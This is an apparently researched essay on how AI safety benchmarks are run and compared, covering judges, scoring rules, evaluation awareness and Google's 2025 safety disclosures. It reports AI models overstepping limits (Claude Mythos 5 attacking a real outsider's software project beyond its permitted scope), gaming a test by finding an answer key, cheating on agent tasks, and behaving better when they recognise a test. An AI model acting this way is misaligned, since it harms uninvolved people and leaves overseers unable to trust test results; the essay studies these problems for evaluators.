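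Astra's 59% guessing rate is the share of questions it answered wrongly, instead of declining, among those it didn't get right. Most of its answers can still be right, and only Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the same questions. Suppose that Astra answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and Argon 50 (invented figures). Astra then answers 59% of the remaining 40 wrongly, or about 24, while Argon gives 2 wrong answers and declines 48 questions. Astra's user gets ten more right answers, but 28% of the answers Astra gives are wrong, compared with 4% of Argon's. If Astra answered 95 of the 100 correctly, the same guessing rate would produce only 3 wrong answers. Working out how often a model will mislead its users therefore requires both its accuracy and its guessing rate.

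The index gives little weight to any of this. Artificial Analysis (2026) assigns 10% of the total to accuracy on these questions and 5% to not guessing. The other 85% covers coding, science, office work and a hard exam. If the index is a simple weighted average, cutting Astra's guessing rate from 59% to Argon's 4% would add 55 × 0.05, or less than 3 points, to its score. Astra leads Argon by about 12 points. A company could gain more by improving its model's coding than by training it to admit when it doesn't know. No part of the index directly measures resistance to misuse.

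Guessing doesn't simply rise with capability either. Carbon ranks above Argon and guesses more, as Franzen (2026) also reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. But in September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra guessed far less than its weaker predecessor, 51% compared with 92%. Artificial Analysis has since revised the questions, so OpenAI's later figure of 59% doesn't mean its models have got worse.

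### Why there is no single order of safety

No model did best on all of these tests, so ranking them from safest to least safe requires deciding how much each failure matters. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.8% against 4.1%) but guesses more (59% against 50%).

Suppose that a company gives a model equal numbers of agent tasks and factual questions beyond its knowledge. Suppose also that the published rates hold in its office, which they may not, since Gray Swan chose its scenarios to reveal cheating. If each case of cheating costs C and each wrong guess costs W, Astra is the safer choice when

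(4.1 − 0.8) × C > (59 − 50) × W

or when one case of cheating costs more than about 2.7 times as much as one wrong guess. For a company whose agents manage servers, it almost certainly does, because a deleted database costs more than a wrong date in a report. For a library that uses the model only to answer readers' questions, cheating on agent tasks hardly matters, and Gemini 4 Argon looks better than either.

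More tests would not settle the order, because each can rank the models differently. In Gray Swan's tests of safeguards, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The figures for biological weapons were 2.9% and 6.2%. Astra also cheated less than Neon, which cheated at a rate of 8.0%. But according to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest on the tracker at resisting hidden instructions. A company whose agents read email from strangers might care most about that result.

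Even tests of the same kind of misconduct can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated cyber tests, with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. Both results may be accurate, since the tasks were different, but a buyer who read only one of the reports would get the opposite impression of which model is safer from a buyer who read only the other.

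## How far do safety results depend on how the test is run?

OpenAI and AISI ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders after giving them different tasks. Safety results can also change when the tasks stay the same. Prompts, scaffolds and extra attempts affect them as much as they affect capability scores. Safety tests add their own choices for the tester: whether to leave the safeguards on, which version to test, how hard to push the model, who judges the answers and how to count unclear ones. The result may also depend on whether the model recognises the test, which the tester doesn't control.

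### Safeguards and versions

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards when they want to know the worst it could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled and, at the time, with access to the open internet.

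Suppose a model helps with 30 of every 100 harmful requests, and a filter blocks 95% of that help. The failure rate is 30% without the filter and 1.5% with it. The filtered rate is closer to what an ordinary customer could get, but the unfiltered rate matters more if someone steals the model or finds a way around the filter. Comparing one developer's filtered result with another's unfiltered result would give almost no evidence of which model is safer.

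Safety results also depend on which version of the model is tested. According to Google's technical report, outside testers examined the May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the stable June release, which answered in a different style and scored higher on several benchmarks. The testers found that the preview was much better at cyber tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and this was probably still true in June. Any findings about its tone or refusals are less certain to have carried over, because a modest update can change such behaviour, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o that April.

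### How hard the tester pushes

Many safety tests now use one language model (the auditor) to play the user and another (the judge) to grade the conversation. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much the auditor and the judge each affect the score. Their example is a Norwegian public agency that has to choose a model without a suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian. In their tool, SimpleAudit, an auditor talks to the model being tested about a prepared scenario. A judge then grades the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and the tool converts the average grade to a scale of 0 to 100.

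The researchers ran many combinations of model, auditor and judge ten times each. For each factor, they divided the variation due to that factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The resulting share was 52% for the model under test, 28% for the auditor and 25% for the judge. These shares need not add up to 100% because each has a different denominator. The tested model mattered most, as it should, but the choice of auditor and judge also had a substantial effect.

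The strongest auditor, like the strongest scaffold, is useful for finding the worst a model can do, but not for comparing two models. With GPT-5 as the auditor, playing the user, even the safer models got low scores, and the differences between models largely disappeared. An auditor can also be too weak to put the models under any pressure.

Results also depend on which attack is used. In Google's email test, Beam Search almost never succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but TAP succeeded more than half the time.

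### The judge

Gautam and colleagues also compared smaller judge models with GPT-5. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 graded as serious. Two larger judges did so in about 10% of cases. Some of that 10% is probably noise, since GPT-5's grades differed from its own earlier ones in 4% of cases.

Judges can also err in the direction of severity. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked language models to decide whether to flag pieces of content as unsafe. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu was studying content moderation, not the grading of safety tests, but the same errors would distort a benchmark. If a share h of a model's answers is really harmful, the judge will report

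measured rate = h × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − h) × false-alarm rate

The table applies this formula to two imaginary models, one that gives harmful answers 10% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time.

| Judge | False alarms | Misses | Reported rate if 10% are harmful | Reported rate if 30% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 86% | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 13% | 21% |
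| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% | 17% | 31% |

All three judges rank the two models in the right order, but Llama would make both look very bad, with a gap so small that chance could easily reverse the order. OLMo would report a gap of 7 points instead of the real 20, and would make the worse model look better than it is. GPT-5.4 mini comes closest to the truth, although it would still exaggerate the better model's failures.

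### What to do with unclear answers

Some answers neither help with a harmful request nor refuse it, but testers still have to score them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, August 2026) showed how much the choice of score can matter. For this audit, the researchers tested 26 small open models on five safety suites, collecting more than 740,000 answers. Four of the suites score a safe answer 1, a harmful one 0 and an ambiguous one 0.5, either by design or after the researchers converted the results. The fifth, BBQ, is multiple-choice.

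The rankings changed from suite to suite. StableLM 2 1.6B came first on AirBench, which draws its prompts from government regulations and company policies, but tied for 12th on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Model size was also a poor predictor of rank. On AirBench, the two smallest versions of GPT-2 beat the two larger ones.

Ambiguous answers were very common on some suites. The table shows three models' results on HarmBench and how their scores change under different scoring rules. The scores in the last three columns are calculated from the published shares.

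| Model | Harmful | Unclear | Safe | Unclear = 0.5 | Unclear = 0 | Unclear = 1 | Unclear left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13% | 10% | 77% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1% | 86% | 13% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Danube 3.1 4B | 47% | 35% | 18% | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

GPT-2 Small ranks as the safest of the three models if the tester counts unclear answers as safe or leaves them out. It ranks as the least safe if the tester counts them as harmful, even though its answers are the same. The model is so weak that it rarely gives a clearly harmful answer, and it rarely refuses either.

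Shaik and colleagues found that unclear labels were more common for harder prompts and less fluent answers. A program trained on such features could predict fairly well which answers from unfamiliar models would be labeled unclear. The label's score of 0.5 therefore partly measures how well a model writes, though a reader may mistake it for partial safety. Shaik and colleagues recommend publishing the share of unclear answers and suggest multiplying the average score by the share of clear ones. That would cut GPT-2 Small's score from 0.56 to 0.08. The drop is a useful warning about the test, but it would be unfair to judge the model by the lower score.

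They also compared two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on 6,400 HarmBench answers from 16 of the models. The judges gave the same label 75% of the time and directly contradicted each other only 4% of the time. But according to the published counts, GPT-4o labelled 6.8% of the answers harmful, while Llama labelled 15.6% harmful. A developer could therefore more than halve its reported rate of harmful answers by using GPT-4o as the judge instead of Llama.

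These problems are smaller for larger models, which received far fewer unclear labels on AirBench. They were also small on Simple Safety Tests, a suite of 100 short, obviously dangerous requests, where changing how unclear answers were counted moved models by only about one place. The audit is good evidence that an average can hide the reason for a model's score, but because of these results it is weak evidence that frontier rankings are wrong.

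### What a sound comparison needs

No answer key can show how safe a model is, so Gautam and colleagues propose three checks on the test itself. The tester must first fix the scenarios, grading rules, auditor, judge, sampling settings and number of runs, because changing any of them creates a different test.

The test should then detect a difference that the tester already knows about. The researchers used pairs of models that were similar except that one had lost its tendency to refuse. They measured how well the test separated the two models by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen run of the intact model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Theirs was between 0.89 and 1.00 with reasonably capable auditors and judges.

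The tested model should also account for more of the variation than the auditor or the judge does, as it did in the experiment. Finally, the score should be stable when the tester repeats the whole procedure. A single run with the intact models was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and an average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. The 0.9 figure understates the variation because the nine runs are among the ten. If single runs vary as much as these did, an average of ten will typically be nearly 3 points away from the long-run average.

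The researchers tried the method on two families of models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, each in four sizes. Borealis scored higher at every size, by 0.8 to 14.2 points, and only the smallest gap was within the noise. But in the language scenarios, Borealis had more of the most severe failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. The best Borealis model averaged only 43.7 out of 100. An agency could reasonably call Borealis the safer choice for health advice and still decide that neither family was ready for public use.

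Passing these checks doesn't prove that a test predicts real harm. The known difference was a tendency to refuse, so the method might miss a model that refuses properly but leaks private data. SimpleAudit does nothing to stop a model from recognising the test, and the researchers leave open whether that matters for the models they studied.

### Can models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make safety results misleading. A model that recognizes an honesty test can pass by being honest only until the test ends, whereas it would still have to solve the problems in a mathematics test.

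Capability tests can also become unreliable when a model recognizes that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was facing BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 records of conversations and agent tasks from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The score is again AUROC, here the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best result from nine frontier models as 0.83 overall and 0.95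 on agent tasks.

EvalDetectBench is a newer version of the same experiment, with 746 records and 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 for the lowest score, so it would pick out the test in about three of every four pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89. Newer models did better within each of the three commercial families, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.87.

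This measurement also depends on its settings. Needham and colleagues chose questions that worked well with GPT-4.1, which understated some other models' scores by up to 0.08. The source of the "real" conversations matters too, because every judge in one experiment found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. A difference of a few hundredths between two models therefore means little, but the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 is probably too large for these settings to explain.

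These scores show how well models can tell whether they are being tested when someone asks them directly. They don't show how often models consider that question during a test, or whether doing so changes their behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined its models' internal states. It found signs that the models thought they were being tested on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The models often did not mention this, so their written remarks don't settle either question.

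### Why an average can't reveal the difference

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate of the same behaviour in real use

They give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test runs, when its developer accepts anything up to 10%. If other evidence suggests an ED of −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the model fails the standard it appeared to meet.

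More testing of the same kind would not reveal that a model behaves worse in real use than in tests. A model that always behaves well in test-like situations and never in realistic ones would average 50% over an equal mixture of the two. So would a model that behaves well half the time in both. Distinguishing these models requires separate results for each kind of situation, and most benchmarks contain only test-like ones.

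### The replayed attack

In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people or organisations. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

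In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario with a simulated internet and gave the model more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, even in situations where it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When explicitly told not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Newer Claude models attacked less, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all.

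The researchers then tested eight models on 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
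| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead.

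The fall from Mythos 5 to the newer Claude models may have happened because Anthropic made its models better behaved, or because the newer models detected that they were being tested. The possibility of a test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of the newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

Some arithmetic narrows the possibilities. Suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises the test, and that it recognises a share r of the runs. Then

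observed attack rate = (1 − r) × attack rate in the other runs

If a newer model were just as inclined to attack as Mythos 5, at 60%, it would have to recognise about 98% of the runs as tests to bring its observed rate down to 1%. If it recognised 80% of them, its rate in the rest would be 5%, still a large improvement on 60%. Recognition can therefore explain the whole fall only if the newer models recognise nearly every run. Some real improvement seems likely, but nobody knows what share of the runs they recognise, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

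Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may attack more freely than it would in real life if it thinks its targets are imaginary. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do on a real network. In July, however, Mythos 5 said its targets were simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

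### Experiments that change what the model believes

Researchers can try to separate the two readings by changing whether a model recognises that it is being tested, while keeping the rest of the test the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this by editing the model's written reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert behaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed thoughts about testing and decreased when they inserted them. This is direct evidence that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour. The same project had trained a model not to scheme. That training improved the model's behaviour but also made it more aware of its situation, so part of the apparent success may have come from recognising the test.

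Other experiments gave different results, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several of them. Knecht and colleagues also added and removed statements about testing, but in open-weight reasoning models, and found at most small effects on the answers. Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal awareness of a test and found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied by model.

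Differences in method may partly explain the conflict. Deleting a sentence about testing doesn't necessarily stop the model from recognizing a test, especially if training has already taught it how to behave in situations that look like tests. The experiments also used different models and measured different behaviour, and recognizing a test may affect a model's tendency to act covertly more than its answers to questions.

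Changing a model's internal activity tests more directly whether recognising a test alters its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently whenever it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. They knew the right answer in advance because they had trained the difference into the model. Nobody has that check for an ordinary commercial model, and outsiders normally can't access its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also repeats a warning from earlier work that internal signals may reflect the format of a prompt rather than the model's recognition of a test.

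Testers can instead make the test more realistic. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. This is probably the best remedy for outside testers, since it needs no access to a model's internals, but it may not keep working. Six months later, AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay of the July incident because the model recognised the simulation too often. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the testing so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

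## Did the race affect what developers tested and disclosed before release?

Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release of 25 March 2025, Google DeepMind told TIME that August. The institute's tests, however realistic, therefore couldn't have informed the decision to release the model. By August, Google had published its own safety results in four instalments, the first of them three weeks after the release.

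### What Google published, and when

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Benchmark scores |
| 16 April | 22 | A first model card, with five automated safety results |
| 28 April | 34 | Results of dangerous-capability tests, and a mention of outside testers |
| 9 May | 45 | Revised results, and a partial retest for the May preview |
| June | about 84 | A technical report, with results for email attacks and outside testers' findings |
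| 29 August | 157 | The names of three outside testers, and the timing of the UK institute's access |

The newsletter Transformer noted in release week that the launch announcement did not contain the word "safety". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google releases such models in a limited way to collect feedback and publishes the card when the finished product comes out, and that it had already run safety tests on this one. But days earlier, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, so the release was hardly limited.

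The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven pages after the cover, and less than two of them concern safety. It reports that the model broke Google's content rules slightly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and names excessive refusals and a "preachy" tone as its main safety limitations. It lists dangerous-capability tests among Google's evaluations, but gives no results from those tests.

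The most important omission was the cyber alert, the test result that led Google to think a revised model might reach its critical level for help with cyberattacks within months. Google disclosed the alert before the June report, in the 9 May version of the model card and probably also in the 28 April version, which TIME describes as reporting significant improvements in hacking. The March model solved 4 of the 12 hard key-skills challenges, and the June model solved 6. The May card still listed refusals and tone as the main safety limitations, one page before it reported the alert.

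Some of the missing results were reassuring. The March model did not consistently help with the hardest stages of making biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it solved only 2 of 11 challenges that tested its awareness of its own situation. Readers in March had not seen these results, so they had as little basis for calling the model dangerous as for calling it safe.

The figures Google did publish in April also changed. The April card reported that violations in answers about images were 4.2% lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The May card put the reduction at 0.8% for the same March model. For English text, the reported reduction grew from 3.6% to 7.0%. Google said it had improved its evaluations and warned readers not to compare the cards directly. Better evaluations are a legitimate reason to revise the figures, but the revisions mean the April results were a poor guide even to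 the few things they covered.

Neither card dates the dangerous-capability tests, so outsiders can't tell whether Google knew about the cyber alert on 25 March and kept quiet about it, or released the model without knowing. The April card says that "a range of evaluations" took place before release, and its list of evaluation types includes the dangerous-capability ones. But when a spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April what Google had completed before release, they named only development and assurance evaluations. The May card also says that tests of Gemini 2.0 had given Google confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google could have relied on that argument to release the model before finishing the new tests.

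### Did Google break its promises?

In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" more powerful than the industry's best models at the time. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including any for dangerous capabilities that could be disclosed responsibly, and the results of adversarial testing. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that this promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because Google was advertising the model's lead on benchmarks, it would have had difficulty arguing otherwise.

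At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories pledged to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, to report its capabilities and limitations publicly, and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing those risks. Both sets of promises were voluntary.

In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of the Seoul pledge on risk assessment, because Google published its first safety report weeks after release and did not mention external testing. PauseAI calls Google's failure to say whether governments had tested the model an explicit violation, because reporters had asked Google directly.

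This distinction seems right. The first pledge asks companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google can claim to have kept it by testing internally. The pledge to explain the role of outsiders is more definite, and Google's technical report partly fulfils it. The report says that Google paid civil society groups and companies to test the May preview, and that these testers could turn off the safety filters. But it does not name them or say whether any government was involved.

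On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. The testers' names and dates would settle most of the remaining questions about the March release.

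Google had called the accusation "inaccurate" in April. In August it replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK institute, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". That was true, but the institute checked the March model too late to affect its release. The White House promise, as the press quoted it, set no deadline, so Google can say it kept that promise, though late. Google's record on the Seoul pledge about outsiders is harder to defend, because it did not properly meet that pledge until it answered TIME in August.

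### Llama 4 and GPT-4.1

Other companies also disclosed little that spring. Meta released Llama 4 in April with an Arena score from a different version of the model. Llama 4's model card was about as short and general as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety researchers criticised it for the same reasons, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025).

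OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, another April release. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored higher on many benchmarks. The benchmark comparison was accurate. In Google's May card, GPT-4.1 scores 66.3% on GPQA Diamond and 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while o3 scores 83.3% and 69.1%.

OpenAI was using a low rank as a reason not to publish. Rank is a reasonable way to decide which model to test first, since weaker models usually have fewer dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI was also telling customers that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o. Its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level that would have stopped a release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that outsiders could not know whether the improvements had taken GPT-4.1 past that level.

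### Was competition the cause?

Critics thought the race had affected testing and disclosure. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's model card part of "a race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that companies were under more pressure to be first than they used to be. Both were interpreting events from outside the companies, and the more direct evidence is mixed.

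Companies have said that competition affects when they release models. In an interview quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that letting OpenAI go first with a chatbot had been costly and that such restraint was "not sustainable". If rivals kept releasing better models while Anthropic waited, he said, it would "stop existing as a company". When Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users, it said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". This is evidence of hurry, though Google did not mention rivals or say that it had cut any tests short.

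OpenAI went further by explicitly tying one of its safety rules to competitors' releases. Kahn and Nolan report that its revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. This rule covers future decisions, and there is no sign that it affected GPT-4.1. The revision also removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI would assess before release, but there is no evidence that competition led to that change.

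Accounts from staff are scarcer. Wired reported in March 2025 that several reviewers at Google had quit because they felt the company had not fully addressed their concerns about various launches. Transformer, which relayed the story, added that Google's trust and safety teams had since created new roles. These accounts make it more plausible that Google rushed its checks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they concern other products.

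Everything else is inference from timing. Bankston thought the late, thin model card suggested that Google hadn't finished its tests, but he also said Google might have finished them and decided to publish results only once a model was available to all users. Google's statement that it would publish a full technical report "once per model family" fits the second explanation. Such a policy would delay reports even without competitors, although a company that releases three versions in three months has an obvious reason to adopt it.

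Google had a motive to hurry. If it had held the model until 28 April, when it published its dangerous-capability results, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have launched 12 days after OpenAI's o3, which scored higher on the Epoch index, and would never have held the record there. But Google would have needed to wait that long only if its tests were unfinished in March. If it already had the results, publishing them with the model would have meant a few days of writing and some embarrassment, but Google would have kept its place in the race.

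Competition also can't fully explain the missing report, because companies under the same pressure behaved differently. OpenAI published a safety report with o3 on 16 April, the same day Google released its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But OpenAI was inconsistent. Its report on Deep Research, a tool launched in February, came 22 days late, the same delay as Google's. Competition probably did encourage Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro early, but the missing report looks more like a choice about disclosure. Google could test this interpretation by publishing the dates of its safety tests.

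### What has changed since 2025

Google disclosed more about Gemini 3 Pro, although the race had not slowed. In November 2025, the month of the model's release, it published a separate report on the model's dangerous capabilities. The report included outside testers' findings and the model's failed attempts at 13 simulated attacks. Google's launch announcement also said that the UK institute had received early access, and named the three companies that Google had taken five months to identify to TIME.

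The EU's AI Act now adds legal duties to developers' voluntary promises. These duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they expected the chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model within its scope.

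Under the Code, a provider must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. By the same date, it must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted report that includes all relevant test results, how the provider obtained them, and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office may allow up to 15 extra working days if it believes the provider is acting in good faith, but the provider must then send an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 16 working days after release and would have contained far too little information to qualify. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that could undermine its case for safety, it must reassess the risks before releasing the change.

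The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators, with limited exceptions. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Those four weeks are longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record on the Epoch index, so a company that voluntarily waited that long could lose all its time in first place. A binding rule removes much of that disadvantage by making rivals wait too, which is a good reason to have one even if every developer means well.

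The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €300 billion, the maximum fine would be €9 billion.

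These duties inform the regulator more than the public, because the full report goes to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies should publish high-level summaries when needed to reduce risks. Someone comparing models on a leaderboard may therefore find no published safety report for one of them, even when its provider has followed the Code.

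### When a low benchmark score reduces a developer's duties

The Code does let a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than another partly on the basis of benchmark scores. It reverses the usual logic of a leaderboard, because the new model has to score no higher than the old one. The provider must make the case separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks, and meet three conditions:

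- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores are all equal to or lower than those of a "safe reference model", within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date benchmarks of both general capability and capabilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that do not materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards, and has no other reasonable grounds, to expect a material increase in risk.

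The provider must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the provider developed that model itself. The safety margin must be wide enough to allow for measurement errors. A model that meets the conditions does not need outside evaluation for that risk. If it meets them for every risk the provider has identified, the provider does not need to update its report every six months.

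The versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro show how demanding the second condition is. The May preview scored lower than the March version on GPQA Diamond and solved the same number of hard key-skills challenges. But it solved 13 of the 28 medium challenges, up from 11, and scored 5.2 points higher on LiveCodeBench. To treat the preview as no riskier than the March version for cyberattacks, Google would have had to argue that these increases were too small to matter. Google did use a similar argument when it repeated only some of the cyber tests on the preview and relied on the March results for every other area.

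OpenAI's reason for not reporting on GPT-4.1 would not have been enough under this rule. OpenAI argued that the model scored lower than another model on many benchmarks, but the rule requires it to score no higher on all the relevant ones. The argument also did not address propensities or safeguards.

The rule is sensible because a low score can help to rule out a capability. However, a developer that wants a low score can get one by using a poor scaffold or a short thinking budget. To prevent this, the Code requires state-of-the-art methods for bringing out what a model can do, but regulators would have to check the settings to enforce this requirement.

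The definition of a safe reference model is also broad. Any model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without going through the Code's full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore serve as a reference. Few new models at the top of a leaderboard will benefit, since they normally outscore their predecessors, but smaller and cheaper ones might.

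### Ranking companies instead of models

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades developers on their safety practices. A panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas, using public documents and the company's answers to a survey, and averages these into an overall grade. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received grades in the D range. A ranking alone would not have shown that even the top companies were well short of an A.

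One indicator behind the grades covers how hard companies try to bring out their models' dangerous capabilities in tests. The Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the EU Code's requirements as its standard and checks whether a company varied computing power, scaffolds, tools and prompts. This is more useful to know than whether the company ran a test at all, because a weak set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. The comparison covers one model or model family per company, and Google's is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

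The Index is a limited measure of safety. The Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and its choice of questions reflects its own priorities. Averaging also requires judging how much each area matters, and a company with good governance and weak safeguards could get the same grade as one with the opposite pattern. The grades apply to companies, so a good grade doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

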